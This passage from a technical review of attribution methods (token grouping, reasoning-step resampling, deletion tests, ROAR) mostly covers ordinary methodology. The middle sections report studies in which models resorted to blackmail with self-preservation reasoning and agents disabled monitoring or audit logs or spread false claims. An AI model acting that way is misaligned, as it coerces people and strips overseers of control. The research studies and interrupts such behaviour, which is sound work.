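MExGen starts with large parts and divides only the important ones. Suppose an article has 30 sentences of 20 words each, and the method needs ten runs of the model per part. Scoring all 600 words would take 6,000 runs, while scoring the 30 sentences would take 300. If the program then splits the three highest-scoring sentences into words and keeps the other 27 whole, the second round has 87 parts and takes 870 runs, bringing the total to 1,170. For news summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split sentences into phrases rather than words, using an automatic grammatical analysis. The user can also choose which sentences to split.

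To limit the number of runs further, their version of LIME removes only a few parts at a time, and their version of the Shapley value considers only a part's neighbours. They compared both with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP package's default method for text, by removing up to 20% of the tokens in order of score. A higher number means a larger change in the output:

| Task and model | LIME version | Shapley version | One part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
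|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM), DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| News summaries (XSUM), Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Question answering (SQuAD), Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Removing one part at a time works almost as well as the more elaborate versions in the first row, which suggests that much of the gain over PartitionSHAP in that row comes from the choice of parts. Users in the survey showed no significant preference between sentence scores and the finer, mixed scores.

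A programming request divides naturally into its requirements. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which uses a language model to split a request into segments such as the task description and a rule about upper and lower case. When the input is code, a parser divides it into the function's first line and its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP deletes combinations of parts, has the model being explained generate a new output for each, and computes Shapley values from how similar the new outputs are to the original. It measures similarity with CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two programs, or with BERTScore if the output is prose. Grouping 200 tokens into 8 parts reduces the possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

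A requirement may score near zero because the model ignored it, which is a likely source of bugs, or because the model met it without needing to read it. The developer has to look at the code to find out which.

Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by inserting an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras in caves, into each request. The sentence received an average of 0.010 to 0.049 of the attribution, depending on the task and model, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores. However, they kept only the cases in which the inserted sentence left the output exactly the same. It therefore had no effect on the complete prompt, and a nonzero score could come only from shortened prompts. In a harder version, the inserted part came from another task. FeatureSHAP gave it 0.009 to 0.035, close to the 0.014 to 0.031 from GPT-5-mini, which estimated the shares just by reading the prompt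 and output. Paired comparisons favoured FeatureSHAP in six of eight cases.

### Statements that rest on earlier statements

When ContextCite explains a single statement, it keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed, which can hide a passage's influence, as in the apple example of the previous section. If a passage gives a man's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the passage scores close to zero for the second sentence because the first sentence already gives the year.

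CAGE, Walker and Ewetz's method for tracing influence through earlier output, can recover the passage's share. In deletion tests, it improved on direct shares by an average of 11% on two datasets of facts and questions and 16% on arithmetic problems. But its shares always add up to one. For the answer about Robert Askin, where even the highest score was close to zero, CAGE would still distribute 100% of the influence over the text, so a user could not tell from the shares that the context as a whole had little effect.

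### Resampling a step of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and this text becomes part of the context for the answer. Deleting one sentence from a finished chain is often uninformative, because later sentences already contain its results. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore cut the chain just before the sentence and let the model continue from there. They compare the final answers with those it reaches when it continues from just after the sentence:

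importance of S = KL( answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. The model may write much the same sentence again, so the calculation uses only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning, measured by the similarity of the two sentences' embeddings. The removal rule is a form of conditional sampling, since the model generates a replacement that fits the preceding text. But everything after the sentence also changes, so the score includes all the sentence's later effects.

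Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and each sentence required 100 continuations. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning initially leads toward 20, since each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19 because the leading zero does not count. In sentence 13 the model switches to converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to this answer. Continuations that started after sentence 13 were correct much more often than those that started before it.

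An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. This misses the role of sentence 13, because by then the model has chosen a better method but has not yet calculated anything. Across all the chains, forced answers gave the most importance to calculations, while resampling gave more to planning and to sentences that reconsider an earlier step. A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still score low under resampling if the plan has already made the model almost certain to carry it out.

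The content of a resampled step can also reappear a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample until the content no longer reappears, and count the attempts this takes. In a test scenario where four models sometimes resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. Continuations in which an idea never returns may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of that idea.

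The effect of a replacement sentence also depended on its source. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains had effects close to zero on average. Sentences the model had generated at that point, with the same meanings, had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail completely. An experimenter who tested only handwritten sentences might conclude that the written reasoning has little influence on the decision.

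### Passages that repeat each other

News articles, search results and messages often state the same fact several times. If any one statement of it is enough for the answer, deleting a single passage changes nothing, as in the (1 OR 1) example of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 3 if at least one of n passages remains and −4 if none does. The score of each passage is then:

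| Passages stating the fact | Deleting one at a time | Linear fit with equal weights, no penalty | Shapley value | Drop when all are deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 7 |

The third column is ContextCite's calculation without the LASSO penalty. A passage changes the output only if the random deletions have removed all its duplicates, which has probability 1/2^(n−1). With ten copies the scores are almost zero, and the penalty would probably make them exactly zero. The Shapley values shrink more slowly and still add up to 7, but no single value shows that the other copies could replace that passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can make their linear model fail, and suggest checking its predictions on a few shortened contexts that were not used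 to fit it.

Merging the duplicates into one part would solve the problem, but the user has to find them first. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, searches for such groups among the messages that software agents receive from one another. The explained output h is the log-odds of one action against a stated alternative, such as turning monitoring off or leaving it on, limited to between 0 and 4 bits. If M is the set of all messages, each message i gets two scores:

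necessity of i = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency of i = h(only i) − h(no messages)

An average such as the Shapley value can give the same scores to two redundant messages, each sufficient but not necessary, as to two messages that work only together, each necessary but not sufficient. Chidichimo uses measures of sufficiency and necessity, along with two searches, to select at most eight messages. It then tests every combination of them and picks the smallest group whose removal eliminates at least 70% of the support that the messages gave the action.

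### Replaying an agent's decision

Chidichimo then deletes the selected group and has the agent repeat only that one decision several times, with the same instructions. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses the same design to test whether an agent failed because of what its context contained. Rerunning the whole task would take a lot of computation and be hard to interpret, since later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

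The first test used conversations with planted messages that together supported a forbidden action. With all messages present, the agent took the action in 93% of replays. Deleting the single most necessary message reduced this to 45%, and deleting the selected group reduced it to 6%. Redundancy accounts for much of the difference. For redundant pairs, the rate fell from 99% to 81% after the best single deletion and to 7% after the group deletion. For redundant triples, the rate was 99% after the single deletion and 10% after the group deletion.

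Chidichimo repeated the test in other settings, including messages that agents had written themselves, the game Among Us, in which players vote to expel hidden impostors, and a scheduling task in which hostile agents spread a false claim about someone's travel plans:

| Replayed decision | Qualifying cases | Repeated with full context | Repeated after group deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action, planted messages | 1,670 | 93% | 6% |
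| Disabling audit logs, agents' own messages | 485 | 98% | 9% |
| Wrong vote in Among Us | 130 | 89% | 39% |
| Correct vote in Among Us | 266 | 92% | 54% |
| False answer about travel plans | 220 | 58% | 2% |

The method classified 61% of the logging violations and 188 of the 220 false answers as redundant, so the problem is common outside constructed examples. In the scheduling task, it deleted 8.2 of 16.8 messages on average. Deleting the same number at random left 41% of the answers false, so most of the effect came from which messages the method chose. All the figures cover only cases where the messages measurably supported the decision.

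The correct votes show that the method finds what sustains a decision, whether or not the decision is good. When the wrong votes were replayed, 63% still went against an innocent player, often a different one. A deletion can also be effective when the explanation is incomplete. On two tasks that Chidichimo had not used to tune the method, it identified exactly the planted messages in 65% of redundant pairs and 73% of redundant triples.

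GPT-6 Astra, given the transcript and asked which messages had contributed, identified exactly the planted group in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations. A capable reader can evidently recognise messages that support a forbidden action. Astra was less accurate at predicting whether the agent would take the action. Its ratings scored only 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the action's probability, computed from the agent's own model, scored 0.98. The probability has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from the same model that makes the decision. For the same reason, reading the messages cannot fully replace running the model to find out what caused its decision.

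## Testing an attribution when the test also removes features

A deletion test removes the parts of an input in order of their attribution scores, and a steeper fall in the output counts as a better result. Whoever runs the test must choose which output to measure, which parts to remove and what to put in their place. Computing the attribution required the same three choices, so the test favours attributions whose choices match its own.

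A model that adds two numbers is enough to show the circularity. Let f = x₁ + x₂, let the input be (9, 6), and let the averages in the data be 8 and 1. With a baseline of zeros, the scores are 9 and 6, so x₁ ranks first. With the averages as the baseline, they are 1 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. Deleting the top-ranked number lowers the output from 15 to these values:

| Fill used by the test | Zero-baseline ranking (x₁ first) | Average-baseline ranking (x₂ first) | Winner |
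|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 9 | Zero baseline |
| Average | 14 | 10 | Average baseline |

Each attribution does better than the other on the test that uses its own baseline. Both sets of attribution scores are exact, so doing worse on a test does not mean an attribution contains an error.

The choice of parts can also bias a test. Suppose a segment of 100 pixels scores 5 and a segment of 10 pixels scores 2. A test that removes one segment at a time starts with the large one. A test that removes 10 pixels at a time should start with the small one, which has the higher score per pixel. An attribution method could also gain an advantage by explaining the same output that the test measures, although this did not fully account for the results of the backdoor benchmark for image classifiers.

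Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores, so a ranking can do well even if the scores are far from satisfying completeness. Nguyen's ranking did so for a language model.

### How far the fill changes the ranking of methods

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that the problem exists for every linear model. If the test sets removed pixels to zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and gradient × input get the best possible deletion scores. If it adds uniform noise to them, the best scores go to the plain gradient and to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's value times its coefficient, while adding noise changes it by the noise times the coefficient, regardless of the pixel's value.

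They found the same instability when they tested more than 15 methods on ResNet-50. The deletion ranking changed substantially with the fill. The insertion ranking was more stable, but this was because the test favours methods that quickly restore something the network can recognise. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of the score came from images far from anything in the training data.

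In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked the same attribution methods in 40 test set-ups, which combined five ways of filling removed segments, four numbers of segments and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the highest-scoring segments first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the lowest-scoring first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, Integrated Gradients came first when patches from training images filled the gaps and last when a diffusion model did. A researcher who wanted to promote a method could therefore choose a set-up in which it ranks first.

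The choice of fill changed the network's average confidence in partly hidden images the most, by 0.188. The number of segments changed it by 0.074, the choice of network by 0.055 and the segments' shape by 0.037.

Blücher and colleagues propose combining the two orders of removal:

SRG = (area under the curve, lowest scores first) − (area under the curve, highest scores first)

Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) takes the curve for removing the lowest-scoring parts first and subtracts the curve for removing the highest-scoring parts first. A fill that confuses the network lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels, and a random ranking scores zero on average. With a single fill, removing the lowest-scoring parts first produces the same images as inserting the highest-scoring parts first, in reverse order, so SRG equals the insertion-minus-deletion score. Across the 40 set-ups, SRG produced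 only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

The subtraction removes the damage a fill does to the network, but the result still depends on how absence is defined. In the example with two numbers, the zero-baseline ranking still scores higher when the fill is zeros, and the average-baseline ranking still scores higher when the fill is averages. Picard and colleagues tried SRG with more methods and fills and also found that it did not make the rankings fully consistent.

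Blücher and colleagues measured how much an attribution gains in a test when both use the same fill for removed features. They computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each set with all four, using two measures. The matching fill won six of the eight comparisons and lost the other two by 0.0015 or less. In their final benchmark, Shapley values scored 0.47 on SRG with the matching fill. The worst mismatch lowered that by about 0.07, to 0.40, which was still above the 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Some of the remaining lead may arise because the Shapley values were computed on the same 25 segments as the test, while relevance propagation produced pixel scores that had to be averaged within each segment.

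### Choosing a fill for a benchmark

Some researchers deliberately fill removed features with a different value from the attribution method's baseline. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour because the Integrated Gradients methods it tests use a black baseline. This removes the advantage those methods would get from a black fill, but it would give an advantage to any method with a mean-colour baseline.

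Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, needed a baseline for a benchmark of more than 50 tables. The options they list are random draws from a uniform or normal distribution, a row with a different label, the most distant row in the data, and a constant such as zero, the mean or the median. They chose zero because, they argue, it suits neural networks by bringing the prediction close to zero. This reason does not apply to XGBoost, which their results also cover, because a decision tree treats zero like any other value on the same side of a split. They acknowledge that the effect of the baseline on their metrics needs more research.

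In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) instead train a neural network to produce attributions that optimize insertion or deletion scores. This is reasonable for someone who wants exactly the ranking that such a test rewards. But high scores on the test used for training are no longer independent evidence, so the paper's results on other measures are stronger evidence.

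Their analysis also shows that a ranking can be best at every step exactly when the best set of n parts is always contained in the best set of n + 1. Suppose part A alone gives a probability of 0.5, while B or C alone gives 0.1. A with either of them gives 0.6, but B and C together give 0.9. The best single part is A, but the best pair is B and C. An insertion test gives a higher score to a ranking that starts with A, since 0.5 + 0.6 is more than 0.1 + 0.9, so the top-scoring ranking doesn't show that B and C together are nearly sufficient.

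### Removing pixels and retraining

If the network has never seen the fill, a fall in accuracy may only reflect its confusion. ROAR (remove and retrain), from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addresses this in three steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as 50%, with the mean colour.
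3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy means a better attribution. To see how much the retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on complete images | 76.68% |
| Trained on complete images, tested with 90% removed | 0.5% |
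| Trained and tested with 90% removed | 63.53% |

Most of the fall without retraining came from the unfamiliar fill, because a retrained model could still reach 63.53% accuracy using the remaining tenth of the pixels. In the main comparison, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did much better.

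But the attributions explain the original network, not the retrained ones. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and a model reads only x₁. An attribution that gives all the credit to x₁ is right about this model. When ROAR removes x₁, the new model learns to use x₂, and accuracy stays the same, as if x₁ had been irrelevant. ROAR thus measures whether the removed parts carry information that a new model cannot find elsewhere, which depends mainly on the data. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and remove increasing shares of the pixels, so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal when they have removed the last copy of the information.

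Retraining also lets a new network learn to predict the class from the outline of a removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues) discusses this leak. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related test, ROAD, so a heatmap's smoothness can affect its test result. Training the original model with the removal rule would avoid switching to a different network.

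### Tests with a known answer

Synthetic data can make removal more natural. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) generates pictures of birds whose body parts can be left out. Removing a beak means drawing the bird again without one, rather than covering part of a photograph with a grey patch. The input parts are also fixed in advance, so the test compares attributions with the effect of removing a beak or a wing rather than a group of pixels.

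Knowing how the data arose still does not reveal what a model learned from it. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated participants who repeatedly chose among four options with changing rewards. In one condition, they chose only by past rewards, apart from some random choices. Xie fine-tuned a LLaMA model to predict the choices, then gave it another participant's rewards in place of the real ones. The table shows how much the loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual choice, increased:

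| What happened to the rewards | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| LLaMA trained without rewards | 0.083 |
| LLaMA trained with rewards, then given another participant's | 0.194 |
| True choice process given another participant's rewards | 2.067 |

With the correct rewards, LLaMA's loss was 0.392, close to the true process's 0.356. It could predict well while relying little on the rewards because past choices contain much of the same information. Loss also rose far less for two other networks than for the true process, by 0.458 for a recurrent network and 0.084 for a Transformer.

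The table's first number measures how much rewards add to prediction once a model can adapt to their absence, which is similar to what ROAR measures. The second measures how much this LLaMA model relies on rewards, and the third measures how much the simulated participants do. An attribution that gave rewards little credit would therefore be right about LLaMA but wrong about the participants. A planted cause is a fair test of an attribution only if the model has been shown to use it, as the networks in the backdoor benchmark were.

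### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot answer some questions, however accurately they are computed. A method is linear in their sense if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, it scores each function separately.

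The theorem concerns a model's behaviour when one feature moves by at most δ from its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take every value in a range that includes this interval and extends beyond it on both sides. The baseline, or at least some of the background distribution, lies in that range but outside the interval, however far away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally satisfy this.

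Take any two behaviours inside the interval, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and any rule that guesses between them from the scores. Let the rule's specificity be its probability of recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity that of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule recognises every falling model with a probability of 0.9, it can guarantee a probability of at most 0.1 of recognising a rising one. Guessing "falling" at random 90% of the time does equally well.

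Suppose two models each have a single feature x, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. Model A outputs x/2. Model B outputs 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires x to have a score of 1 in both. But raising x from 2 to 2.5 increases A's output to 1.25 and reduces B's to 0.5, so a positive score does not imply that raising x would increase the output.

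The theorem is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tables and three image datasets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and used the scores to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output would vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

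The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no attribution method can have a small set of desirable properties at once, so disagreement between methods is unavoidable. For both models, the score of 1 correctly answers how much the output changed between x = 0 and x = 2. It is a mistake to use that score to answer a question about values near 2.

Other tools can answer that question. The gradient at x = 2 is 0.5 for A and −1 for B, which gives the right direction for small changes. For the step to 2.5, one can use 2.5 as the baseline. The scores are then −0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, which correctly indicates that the step would raise A's output and lower B's. If δ is 0.5, this baseline lies inside the interval of interest, so the theorem's first assumption no longer holds.

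One can also run the model on many nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a model responds to a feature, given a limit on how fast its output can change. If the output can change no faster than the feature, testing five random values within 0.05 of the feature's current value detects a response of 0.01 about 92% of the time. They estimate that testing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs.

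### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey number the ten items of their reporting checklist R1 to R10. The first four cover the explained output, the input parts and the removal rule. The table fills them in for the declined applicant from the earlier loan example, compared with approved applicants:

| Item | What to report | Loan explanation |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the number explained | Logistic regression; log-odds of default for this applicant |
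| R2 | The parts, any grouping and any change made for display | Three separate columns; signed scores, not rescaled |
| R3 | The baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 approved applicants, with averages of 0.3, 0.1 and 12 |
| R4 | The value function | Marginal removal: absent columns take values from approved applicants, whatever the other columns contain |

The scores are still 2.0 for utilisation, 1.9 for missed payments and 1.0 for the short history. With these four entries, a reader can tell that the total of 4.9 is the applicant's log-odds of default minus the average among approved applicants.

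The other items cover the path or sampling design (R5), the axioms the method satisfies (R6), the approximation error and random seeds (R7), checks that the scores depend on what the model learned (R8), a measure of faithfulness or stability (R9), and known weaknesses (R10). For this applicant, R10 should include the correlation between utilisation and missed payments.

R9 brings back the circularity, because the checklist does not explicitly ask for the test's own output, parts and removal rule. In one of their completed examples, Sarpong and Commey report an insertion score of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline, but they don't report which fill the test used. Møller and colleagues say blur is the standard fill for insertion, so the attribution and the test may well both have used it.

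In the loan example, a deletion test that draws replacement values from approved applicants would lower the log-odds by an average of 2.0 for utilisation and 1.9 for missed payments, exactly matching the scores. This test could expose a programming error, but it could not show that approved applicants were the right comparison. With replacement values from all applicants, the average falls would be 1.2 and 1.5. The explanation would appear to rank the two columns in the wrong order, although it correctly answers the question stated in R1 to R4.
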